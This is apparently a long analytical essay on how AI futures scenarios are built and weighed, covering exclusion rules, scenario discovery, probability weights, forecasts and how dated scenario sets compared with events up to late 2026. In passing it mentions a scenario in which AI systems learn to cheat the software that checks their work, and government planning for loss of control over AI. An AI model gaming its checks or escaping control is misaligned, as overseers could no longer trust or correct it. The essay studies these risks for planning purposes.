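One rule removes every world that has neither automated research nor a scalable method of alignment. It fixes two answers and leaves seven free, so it removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The centre argues that AI is less likely to become very capable in these worlds, so alignment matters less. It does not argue that they are impossible, and could hardly do so, because neither automated research nor reliable alignment existed when it was writing.

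That is a reason to drop the alignment question in slow worlds, but not to delete the slow worlds where alignment is unsolved. Taken literally, the rule keeps only those slow worlds in which someone has solved alignment. The published scenarios sensibly depart from the rule. In Plateau, AI systems still learn to cheat the software that checks their work. A tree with the alignment question only on branches where AI research has sped up would have avoided the problem.

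The other rule removes combinations in which the United States and China run an all-out AI race even though AI has not sped up AI research. The centre reasons that governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains from such a speed-up. This rule also covers 128 combinations, but the alignment rule has already removed 64 of them, so it removes 64 more and leaves 512 − 128 − 64 = 320.

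This political judgement is doubtful, since governments can spend heavily on a technology because of what they expect it to do. The British office kept a fairly similar scenario, Open Frontier, in which progress slows but the world still splits into American and Chinese spheres of influence and state cyberattacks raise tensions.

The centre's other two rules reduce the total to 210. In explaining one of them, the researchers say they left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. (The answers printed beside the rule describe the opposite case, but 210 combinations remain either way.) With those worlds left out, a government deciding whether to restrict these models would see large-scale misuse in every scenario that includes them, and no scenario would show what is lost by banning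 harmless ones.

The centre kept 210 of 512 combinations and the British office kept 13 of 32, about 41% in each case. Ritchey writes that the pairwise check typically removes 90% or even 99% of combinations. These exercises removed only about 59%, which left much more for people to decide afterwards.

### Grouping and feedback

The centre reduced the 210 remaining combinations to about ten by grouping them into broad stories. For example, its researchers outlined a contest in which AI research speeds up, the American lead is narrow and no treaty exists. They then asked whether changing another answer, such as the one on downloadable models, would change the story's implications for decision-makers. If it would not, they did not make that variation a separate scenario.

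Each of the ten groups represented 21 combinations on average. The centre says it had no fixed number in mind, but also that it expected about ten and set ten as the maximum to avoid overwhelming readers. It seems unlikely that the material would have fallen into ten groups without that limit.

Comments from outside experts changed the set again. The original arms race story ended in acute conflict between the United States and China. Some reviewers thought the powers might instead act more cautiously and settle into a long, divided standoff, so the centre wrote both endings. It also revised an ending of its takeoff story after Chinese developers released strong downloadable models. These changes were probably improvements, but they came from argument and news rather than from the list of combinations.

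The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Endings |
|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

### Back to two variables

The Centre for Future Generations chose its method to get beyond two axes, but it introduces the five scenarios to readers with two variables. One is whether progress is fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual. The other is whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread across several competitors.

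Some scenarios fit these labels badly. In Big AI, five American companies dominate the market, and in one ending they are rumoured to have quietly agreed not to compete. This arrangement is neither a single dominant actor nor ordinary competition.

The two variables also cannot distinguish between the endings of Plateau. In A Bright Winter, progress stalls and people benefit from cheap, widely available AI. In Decentralised Mayhem, a research group strips the safeguards from a powerful downloadable model, and criminals use the results to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. AI development is decentralised in both endings, which differ largely in how capable the downloadable models become and whether their safeguards hold.

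The loss is easy to calculate. With k yes-or-no uncertainties there are 2ᵏ combinations. A two-by-two matrix fixes two of the answers, so each corner stands for 2ᵏ ÷ 4 = 2ᵏ⁻² combinations of the rest:

| Yes-or-no uncertainties | All combinations | Combinations per corner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 |
| 9 | 512 | 128 |

With the mid-sized country's six uncertainties, concentrated takeoff covers 16 different worlds that vary in security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, and Express Train describes one of them.

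Removing combinations makes the corners smaller, but not equally. Of the centre's nine questions, the closest to its two display variables are whether AI has sped up AI research and whether one developer is clearly ahead. Each corner of that grid starts with 128 combinations. After all four exclusion rules, the numbers are:

| | One developer clearly ahead | No clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research has sped up** | 72 | 96 |
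| **AI research has not sped up** | 18 | 24 |

The slow half of the grid shrinks from 256 combinations to 42, mostly because of the two rules about slow worlds. These counts aren't probabilities, so they don't mean a slowdown is unlikely. But the researchers' judgements about relevance removed most of the variety from slow futures before anyone wrote a story.

The longer methods also show readers little more of the whole range. Four stories cover 4 of 64 combinations, or about 6%, and the British office's five would cover about 8% if each stood for one combination. The centre's ten endings would cover about 2% of 512. The longer methods do let a team choose its stories from anywhere in the list, including two from the same corner of a grid, and look up what it has left out. For readers to do the same, the team would have to publish the combinations that survived and its reason for each rejection.

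### Harder to read and to test

Readers can reconstruct a two-by-two matrix from memory much more easily than six scores for each of five scenarios, or ten endings. The longer sets also make it harder to learn from testing a plan. Neighbouring corners of a matrix differ on one axis, so if a plan works in one and fails in the next, the team can look first to that axis for the reason, as long as the stories have not added too many other differences.

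Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy share a capability score but differ on the other five uncertainties. If a scheme to retrain office workers succeeds in Augmented Growth and fails in Transformation Economy, the cause might be that employers replace more staff, that profits go abroad, or that countries cooperate less. To find out, the team would have to change one condition at a time, which means writing some of the scenarios that the selection removed.

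People who use a long set may also shorten it. The Government Office for Science describes how the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios. The department treated high AI capability as a given because it was more concerned with how the country would use advanced AI and who would benefit. It reinterpreted access, security, adoption and global cooperation for health and care, and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then extended these three further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This added depth, but the department had dropped both scenarios in which progress slows. The exercise therefore would not test a hospital staffing plan that relied on very capable AI against a future in which AI fell short.

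## Scenarios built from models, forecasts and single detailed paths

Planners can start from a failure, such as a hospital left short of staff because AI did less than expected, rather than from a list of uncertainties. In scenario discovery, a method developed at RAND, analysts use a computer model to find futures in which a plan fails. The scenario is a description of what those futures have in common.

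Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, recommends this approach for contentious public debates. People who dislike the conclusions drawn from a set of scenarios can dismiss its axes as arbitrary. They can less easily dismiss a scenario that analysts chose because the plan fails in it, although they can still attack the model or the definition of failure.

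### How scenario discovery works

Suppose the mid-sized country builds a model of its public fund of AI shares. Analysts run it 1,000 times, each time changing how much cognitive work AI does, how many suppliers there are, how fast employers adopt AI and what share of the suppliers' profits reaches foreign shareholders. They count the plan as failing if wages and fund payments together leave households poorer than in 2026. Suppose it fails in 200 runs.

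An algorithm then looks for a "box", meaning a few limits on the inputs that enclose most of the failures and little else. Suppose it finds this one: AI does more than 60% of cognitive work, and less than a quarter of the suppliers' profits reaches foreign shareholders. The box contains 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. Two measures show how good it is:

- Coverage is the share of all failures that the box encloses: 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75.
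- Density is the share of enclosed runs that are failures: 150 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.83.

If the analysts raised the profit limit from a quarter to a half, the box might hold 300 runs and 190 failures. Coverage would rise to 0.95, but density would fall to 0.63. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) adds a third measure, interpretability, which falls as the number of boxes and conditions grows. No formula sets the balance between the three, so a person picks from many candidate boxes. The usual algorithm produces these by starting with a box around every run and repeatedly trimming a thin slice from one end of one input's range to raise the density.

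In the country's example, the box includes the flow of profits, which is on neither of its axes, but leaves out the number of suppliers, which is closely related to one of them. A workshop vote could easily have missed this, because people were scoring what mattered in general rather than what would make the fund fail.

The original case study, by Bryant and Lempert (2010), tested a proposed American renewable energy requirement by looking for futures in which it would be especially costly. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, reruns the analysis on the same data and gets slightly different numbers. The data contain 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest.

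| Conditions in the box | Runs enclosed | Cases of interest enclosed | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The three-condition box describes a future in which biomass (plant matter for making fuel) is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive, and people barely cut their consumption when prices rise. The tutorial drops a fourth condition, on the cost of one type of biofuel, because it was not statistically significant. The algorithm found no useful second box for the remaining 21 cases, so almost a quarter of the costly futures have no simple description.

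A density of 0.72 describes the runs that analysts chose to make. It would mean a 72% chance of failure only if they had sampled futures in proportion to their likelihood. The boxes also apply to only one plan. If the country switched from the fund to national computing, it would need new boxes, but it can test any plan against the same matrix.

The method depends most of all on a credible model. Lempert cites a survey of 22 scenario studies in which none of the studies that used simulation models considered surprises. The country could probably model the fund's income. But nobody has a trustworthy model of how citizens lose political influence when the state stops needing their taxes, so a story is still the better tool for that half of its question.

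### Putting probabilities on the four worlds

Without probabilities, the country's table of scores favoured the fund. To use them, the team multiplies each score by the probability of its world and adds the results. For relying on foreign providers, its own estimates give:

0.40 × 1 + 0.10 × 6 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.35 × 8 = 4.55

The table below repeats this for each plan under four sets of weights. Each set lists the weights for concentrated takeoff, dispersed takeoff, concentrated slowdown and dispersed slowdown, in that order.

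| Weights | Foreign providers | National computing | Public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's estimates: 0.40, 0.10, 0.15, 0.35 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 5.10 |
| Slowdown likely: 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 6.50 | 4.70 | 5.10 |
| Equal: 0.25 each | 5.00 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Axes treated as independent: 0.275, 0.225, 0.275, 0.225 | 4.80 | 5.23 | 5.23 |

The fund is the better choice under the team's estimates, but foreign providers are much better if a slowdown with many suppliers is the most likely future. Ministers can choose between them without agreeing on exact probabilities. If the team holds the two mixed worlds at 0.10 and 0.15 and moves probability only between the other two, the fund is better whenever concentrated takeoff has a probability above about 0.32. Ministers then have to judge only whether that world is more or less likely than about one in three, which is much easier to debate than whether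 its probability is 0.40.

Treating the axes as independent makes national computing look as good as the fund, because it overstates the probability of the two mixed worlds, where national computing does best. The correlation between the axes therefore affects which plan to choose as well as which scenarios to write.

An average can also obscure a disastrous outcome. Under the second set of weights, relying on foreign providers averages 6.50 even though it has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 1. A government might reasonably refuse to take that risk with its citizens' livelihoods.

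### Linking scenarios to forecasts

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to weight scenarios better in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs. Planners would first imagine several distant futures, then write clusters of short-term questions whose answers would indicate which future was emerging. Forecasters would assign probabilities to the possible answers. Forecasts on questions that resolve in 2029 can be scored years before forecasts about 2035, so planners would learn fairly soon which forecasters are accurate.

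The country's signpost, a lag of more than a year between the leading systems and the best downloadable model by 2029, would make a suitable question. By the team's own figures, the lag would raise the probability of concentrated takeoff to 0.73, and its absence would lower it to 0.14. The team does not have to wait until 2029 to use this. Its figures imply a 0.44 chance of the lag. If forecasters with a good record put the chance at only 0.2, the probability of concentrated takeoff becomes:

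0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.14 ≈ 0.26

If the other three worlds share the remaining probability in their original proportions, foreign providers score 5.38 and the fund scores 5.12, so a forecast about one observable gap has changed the choice of plan.

The weak point is that the figures 0.73 and 0.14 rest on the team's guesses about how often a lag would occur in each future, and no forecasting tournament can check those guesses before 2035. Using several questions per scenario would help, provided that they don't all measure the same thing.

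In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also want to combine forecasting with scenario planning. They point out that planners who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular decision would change that chance, so they recommend conditional questions. The country could ask how likely the lag would be if a group of governments jointly funded an open model, and how likely it would be if they did not. They also suggest triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own.

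But Sarma and colleagues are wary of the numbers. Few AGI forecasts have resolved, so forecasters have little track record, and their answers depend heavily on a question's wording. In one 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A small change in how the country words its capability pole could move the weights more than any new evidence.

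### Objections to weighting

Planners who oppose probabilities argue, Lempert reports, that the figures become the focus of controversy, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject the whole analysis over one number. If people accept the figures, they can become overconfident. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* similarly prefers a shared, concrete future to "an abstract debate about probabilities". In July 2026 Partnership on AI planned to have unions, companies and civil society groups work backwards from one slow and one fast scenario for 2030.

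People still use probabilities when scenarios come without them. The UN climate panel published its emissions scenarios without probabilities, and many users gave each one equal weight or counted how many scenarios supported each conclusion. If the country's ministers did the same, national computing and the fund would tie.

Lempert traces much of the dispute to the use of scenarios for two different tasks. Scenarios can help people decide what the problem is and what options exist, and probabilities tend to get in the way of that. They can also help people choose from a list of options, which requires some view of what is likely. Companies often use scenarios only for the first task, but governments find it harder to limit them to that. This seems right, and it suggests that the country should write the stories and devise the plans without probabilities, then add rough ones when the cabinet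 has to choose.

### Economic scenarios along one diagonal

Unlike a story, a model can also show whether the quantities in a scenario fit together. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, models the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. In the model, AI takes over or assists with cognitive tasks, output rises, and displaced office workers must look for work in other occupations, such as construction or care work.

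The scenarios differ along two dimensions. Pace is how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains grow. Disruptiveness is how hard a given amount of AI hits workers. These are some of the assumptions and results:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pace:* share of all work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| *Pace:* share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
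| *Disruptiveness:* share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Disruptiveness:* new human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Result:* GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| *Result:* GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| *Result:* workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| *Result:* unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

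Pace and disruptiveness rise together. Displaced workers also find it harder to change occupation in the faster scenarios. The one exception is that employers outside cognitive work advertise new jobs more quickly in those scenarios, which reduces the disruption. If pace and disruptiveness were the axes of a matrix, the three scenarios would lie roughly along its diagonal, from slow and gentle to fast and disruptive, leaving the fast but gentle and slow but disruptive corners empty.

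There are decent reasons for the link. Korinek and colleagues note that people often use chatbots to help with their own work, whereas AI agents mostly do the work themselves, so better agents could bring both faster progress and more replacement. If many workers were displaced at once, they would also compete for the same jobs. But the paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so the empty corners don't show that those futures are unlikely.

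The public seems to expect an off-diagonal outcome. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median answers put AI's abilities in 2030 close to the extreme scenario, but the share of AI use that replaces workers slightly below the modest scenario. Based on these answers, the model projects growth much like that of the substantial scenario.

A footnote in the paper describes a future nearer the slow, disruptive corner. It combines the substantial scenario's pace with most of the extreme scenario's disruptiveness, and assumes that investors are slow to build new capital such as data centres. GDP still ends up 7.2% higher than without AI, but protecting the incomes of cognitive occupations would take 84% of the gain, compared with just over a third in the extreme scenario. The country's fund would therefore have far less to share out. This is arguably the future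 that the fund's supporters should worry about most, but it is not among the three headline scenarios.

Results can also depend on assumptions that are the same in all three scenarios, such as how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, wages for cognitive work adjust at a moderate speed, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjusted immediately, unemployment would be only 2.6%, but wages for cognitive work would be 42% lower than without AI, which a government tracking only unemployment would miss.

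The model also shows a gap in the country's matrix. The capability axis measures what AI can do, but output and jobs depend on capability multiplied by use. If AI could do 50% of all work, as in the extreme scenario, but was used for only 20% of that work, as in the modest scenario, it would do 10% of all work. That is less than the 12% in the substantial scenario. The country could therefore reach the takeoff end of this axis by 2035 and still see moderate effects on jobs.

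The model is precise, but it leaves out politics, catastrophic risks and rapid progress in robotics. It also can't produce a takeoff in which AI research speeds itself up, because physical tasks hold research back and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues describe its research effects as probably a lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions, which makes it easy to fill in the missing corners of the matrix, but not to add factors the model omits.

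### One future in detail

Some forecasters describe a single path in detail, with almost no alternatives. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a dated story about superhuman AI, starting in mid-2025 and centered on a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Near the end, the story splits into a "race" and a "slowdown".

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, each following from the last, then scrapped and rewritten the same way. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The race ending came first, and the other was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so the fork did not come from ranking uncertainties.

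Kokotajlo and colleagues give two main reasons for writing a single detailed path. Working out a whole path makes writers notice connections they would otherwise miss, and concrete claims let others check later who was right. The second reason sets *AI 2027* apart from the intuitive logics tradition, because it aims at predictive accuracy and gives dates, while events can hardly refute a matrix scenario meant only to be plausible.

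A single detailed path covers very little of what could happen. After five fairly likely steps, the country's short Express Train story had only a third of its corner's probability, and *AI 2027* has many more steps. Scoring its claims one by one makes more sense than asking whether the whole story came true.

Readers can also take the date too literally. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Someone could give 2027 a probability of 0.15, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to arrive after 2030. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, reading even one scenario made students more confident, so a vivid story with a year in its title probably needs such a note on its first page.

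### A story about a plan that works

The same group, the AI Futures Project, used the form for a different purpose in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In this story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it mainly as a recommendation. It doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does predict that the effects in the story would follow if they did.

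AI Futures Project wrote its scenario as a story because it wanted to work through the steps instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. It calls this approach scenario scrutiny, and argues that most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of their success.

Scenario scrutiny differs from wind-tunnelling, which tests a finished plan in worlds the plan did not create. In scenario scrutiny, the planner works out how the plan gets adopted and what it then changes, so the scenario has to include the planner's own choices, which are left off the axes of a matrix. Applied to the country's fund, this would expose three conditions that the fund's score of 5 in the table doesn't reflect. Parliament would have to approve the money before most office workers had lost their jobs. The fund would have to buy shares before the suppliers'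 lead became obvious and the price soared. In 2034 the suppliers' home government would still have to let foreigners collect dividends.

The obvious weakness is that the plan's supporters write the scenario in which it succeeds. One reader, commenting on the launch announcement, found the technical detail impressive but thought the politics rested on unstated assumptions, namely that by 2028 political leaders would accept the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence and see relations with China in those terms. The same reader asked why the American government would not take over the AI companies. *AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternative plans, but this does not replace having a critic write the next part of the scenario, which the country could ask its finance ministry to do.

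### From crises to government capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues proposed using many scenarios to list what a government must be able to do, rather than to produce stories. They argue that preparing for one expected crisis works badly. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

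Their library covers four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each threat, they cross three yes-or-no axes and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. The method resembles a small morphological analysis, but its aim is to vary the demands on government as widely as possible.

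For each scenario, raters then judge whether a capability, such as containing a deployed AI system, is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also grade its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under a no-regret rule, for instance, it counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects.

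In a pilot, coordination within government and joint action with other countries came near the top under most ranking rules. The order changed when only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright counted. Coordination within government then qualified in just 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed systems qualified in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the pilot's 13 capabilities, so a government with most of them might still fail.

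These results are very tentative. The researchers did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities with at most two ratings each, and say they hold the rankings lightly. Rating all 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments from each complete set of raters.

Mengesha and colleagues give the scenarios no probabilities, but acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in the library then implicitly weights the threats. With eight scenarios for each of the four threats, a capability that helps only against cyberattacks would be useful in 8 of 32 scenarios, or 25%. Adding eight more cyber scenarios would raise that to 16 of 40, or 40%, even though the world would be no more dangerous. American emergency planners had this problem when 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism.

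The method also gives no guidance on when to invest, and it suits sudden emergencies better than a slow loss of wages or influence. The mid-sized country could still apply it to the most acute crisis in Express Train, when the suppliers' home government threatens to withhold licences. Officials would have to say which office would negotiate, what it could offer in return, and how long hospitals and tax offices could run without the suppliers' AI.

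## How dated AI scenario sets compare with events up to late 2026

Some AI scenario sets cover years that have already passed, so readers can compare them with events. The slow scenarios are the best place to start because some of them give dates for the slowdown.

The Centre for Future Generations finished its set in April 2025. In Plateau, its slowest scenario, AI companies hit a "data wall" by early 2026, having used up most of the good text on the internet. Investors become reluctant to fund large data centres, and AI agents still lose track during long tasks. By late 2026 progress has slowed further. At the start of 2027, the leading company bets on one last enormous training run.

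The World Economic Forum published its matrix in January 2026. In its two scenarios with slow AI progress, AI share prices fall sharply in the mid-2020s. Funding for the most advanced AI then dries up in one, and breakthroughs are "rare and costly" in the other. In AI Disappoints, a scenario from the Government Office for Science's 2023 set, AI improves only "somewhat" between the early 2020s and 2030, and investors are looking for the next big thing.

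### Progress sped up

The slowdown had not come by late 2026. According to one measure cited in the Government Office for Science's 2026 update, the length of software task that AI can complete on its own about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures since 2023. The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

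METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on recent progress. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

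Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance with research. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But even the lowest estimate is above 1, so the uncertainty is about the size of the speed-up.

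Plateau's explanation has proved more accurate than its dates. In that story, AI improves most where software can check the answer, and the gains do not carry over well to other work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and some of AI's most striking advances in 2026 were in mathematics, where people or software can check the answers. These results refute a general plateau by late 2026, but they do not show that AI improved as quickly at messier work. Plateau also correctly predicted that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026.

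### The economy changed less

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds no large effects of AI on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. A minister who looked only at these national statistics could reasonably have placed the world in the slow half of the Forum's matrix.

The most likely explanation is that employers take time to put new abilities to use. In the Forum's fast worlds, large economic effects arrive by 2030, so their absence in 2026 is consistent with those worlds. But it is a reason not to use GDP or productivity as an early sign of AI progress. If AI transforms the economy in 2029, a government that waits for productivity to rise before preparing will have lost several years.

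### How forecasters did

Like the scenario writers, other forecasters allowed for slower progress. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

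| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
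| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

The last row refers to famous problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

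The pattern has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. *AI 2027* was one of the fastest scenarios when it appeared and was also among the more accurate, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

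Todd attributes some of the misses to an error that scenario teams could easily make when they define their poles. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who saw the first rise and projected another two points a year would set the "fast" pole far too low. Expert votes in workshops on which futures are plausible probably have the same bias, since the voters are much like the experts who made the slow forecasts.

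### When a matrix loses a pole

If events rule out one end of an axis in a two-by-two matrix, they rule out two of its four scenarios. Suppose a company using the Forum's matrix becomes certain that AI progress will not be incremental. That eliminates Co-Pilot Economy and Stalled Progress, leaving Supercharged Progress and The Age of Displacement, which differ only in whether workers have AI skills. The matrix leaves out other uncertainties, such as who controls the strongest systems, that may now matter more than skills.

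Ruling out one pole of an axis can also change the odds on the other axis. Suppose the company had given incremental and exponential progress a probability of 0.5 each. It thought skills would be widespread with probability 0.6 if progress was incremental, but only 0.3 if it was exponential, because training takes years. Its overall probability of widespread skills was 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Once events rule out incremental progress, this probability falls to 0.3, even though the company has learned nothing new about training.

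The choice between plans may change too. In the mid-sized country's table of scores, the public fund had the smallest maximum regret. If the country could rule out both slowdown worlds, the fund would tie with national computing, each with a maximum regret of 1. Relying on foreign providers would still have a maximum regret of 4, and its main advantage, the score of 8 in a dispersed slowdown, would no longer count.

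A scenario set built from more uncertainties keeps more scenarios when events rule some out. The centre's list of 210 combinations includes 42 in which AI has not sped up AI research. Removing those would leave 168, which still differ on the other eight questions. The five published stories are more vulnerable, because two of them, Plateau and Big AI, assume fairly limited automation of research.

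### A slowdown could still come

The slow-progress scenarios could still happen. AI progress did not slow in 2025 or 2026, but it could in 2027 or 2028, and most of these sets run to 2029 or 2030.

Whether evidence can rule out a slow pole depends on how the team defined it. If the pole is a level of capability, such as "AI cannot complete a day-long software task by 2030", one success refutes it permanently, because people will not forget how to build the system. AI Disappoints comes close to defining a level. It describes AI in 2030 as "somewhat" better than in the early 2020s, which is no longer believable because AI has already improved far more than that. If the pole is a pace of progress, evidence can rule it out only for the years that have passed.

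A late slowdown would also leave AI more capable than an early one. Suppose AI progresses at twice its old rate for two years from late 2025, then at half the old rate for three years. By late 2030 it will have made 2 × 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5 years of progress at the old rate, slightly more than the 5 it would have made at a steady rate. Governments in 2029 would have to deal with systems much stronger than those of 2026, even though newspapers might well be reporting that AI had stalled.

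There are decent reasons to expect some slowing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that the pace will probably drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. While that share is small, a company can quickly expand reinforcement learning by moving computing power from other uses. Once the share is large, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects further acceleration but allows that bottlenecks could appear, AI companies could stop, or governments could stop them. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though this is weak evidence about 2028 to 2030.

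The Government Office for Science has already changed what its scenarios count as slow progress, and the slow end of the axis in its 2026 set is well beyond the AI of that year. This keeps the scenarios useful, since officials need to plan from where AI is now. But if every new edition starts its slow scenario from the latest models, it will replace any earlier one that proved too slow, and the error will be easy to miss. The office could guard against this by including in each edition a short account of which parts of the previous one events had overtaken.

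### What the makers can fairly be held to

The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations would object to much of this scoring. The Government Office for Science wrote in both editions that its scenarios are not predictions, and that the real future will probably combine elements of several. The Centre for Future Generations says it chose its scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking and diverse. At most one of the five scenarios in each set could happen in full, and probably none will, so it would be unfair to call either set a failure because one scenario did not happen.

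But the reply is a better defense of individual scenarios than of the set. If a set is meant to prepare people for a range of futures, it is fair to ask whether events fell within that range and whether its signposts gave warning.

All these sets pass an easy version of the first test, because each includes fast progress. Passing means little, since an axis from slow to fast will cover almost any pace. A combination is harder to cover, such as the one seen in late 2026, when AI was speeding up AI research while GDP and employment had barely reacted.

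The centre's set does well here. In Diplomacy, capabilities advance rapidly through 2025 and 2026, companies use stronger models internally than they sell, and automation doesn't show up in national economic figures until early 2029. Big AI also has the economic lag, with no major productivity gains in official figures by early 2027. But its account of research was too cautious. AI agents make progress only 50% faster by early 2026, and in one ending they still cannot come up with promising hypotheses in 2028. By late 2026 AI was clearly doing original mathematics, although solving a problem that mathematicians have already posed is different from choosing a good question.

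### Whether the signposts gave warning

The signposts have held up less well than the scenarios themselves. The Forum's measure of AI capability was already close to its maximum when it was published, and its economic indicators lag. FrontierMath would have worked better for a while, but scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later, leaving little room to measure further progress. The length of tasks AI can complete is a better signpost because it has no fixed maximum, although researchers have to keep adding longer tasks.

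One of the centre's nine questions, whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, is precisely worded but hard to answer. METR's doubling is below that threshold but does not settle the question, because METR measured how fast models improve rather than the speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling implies. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

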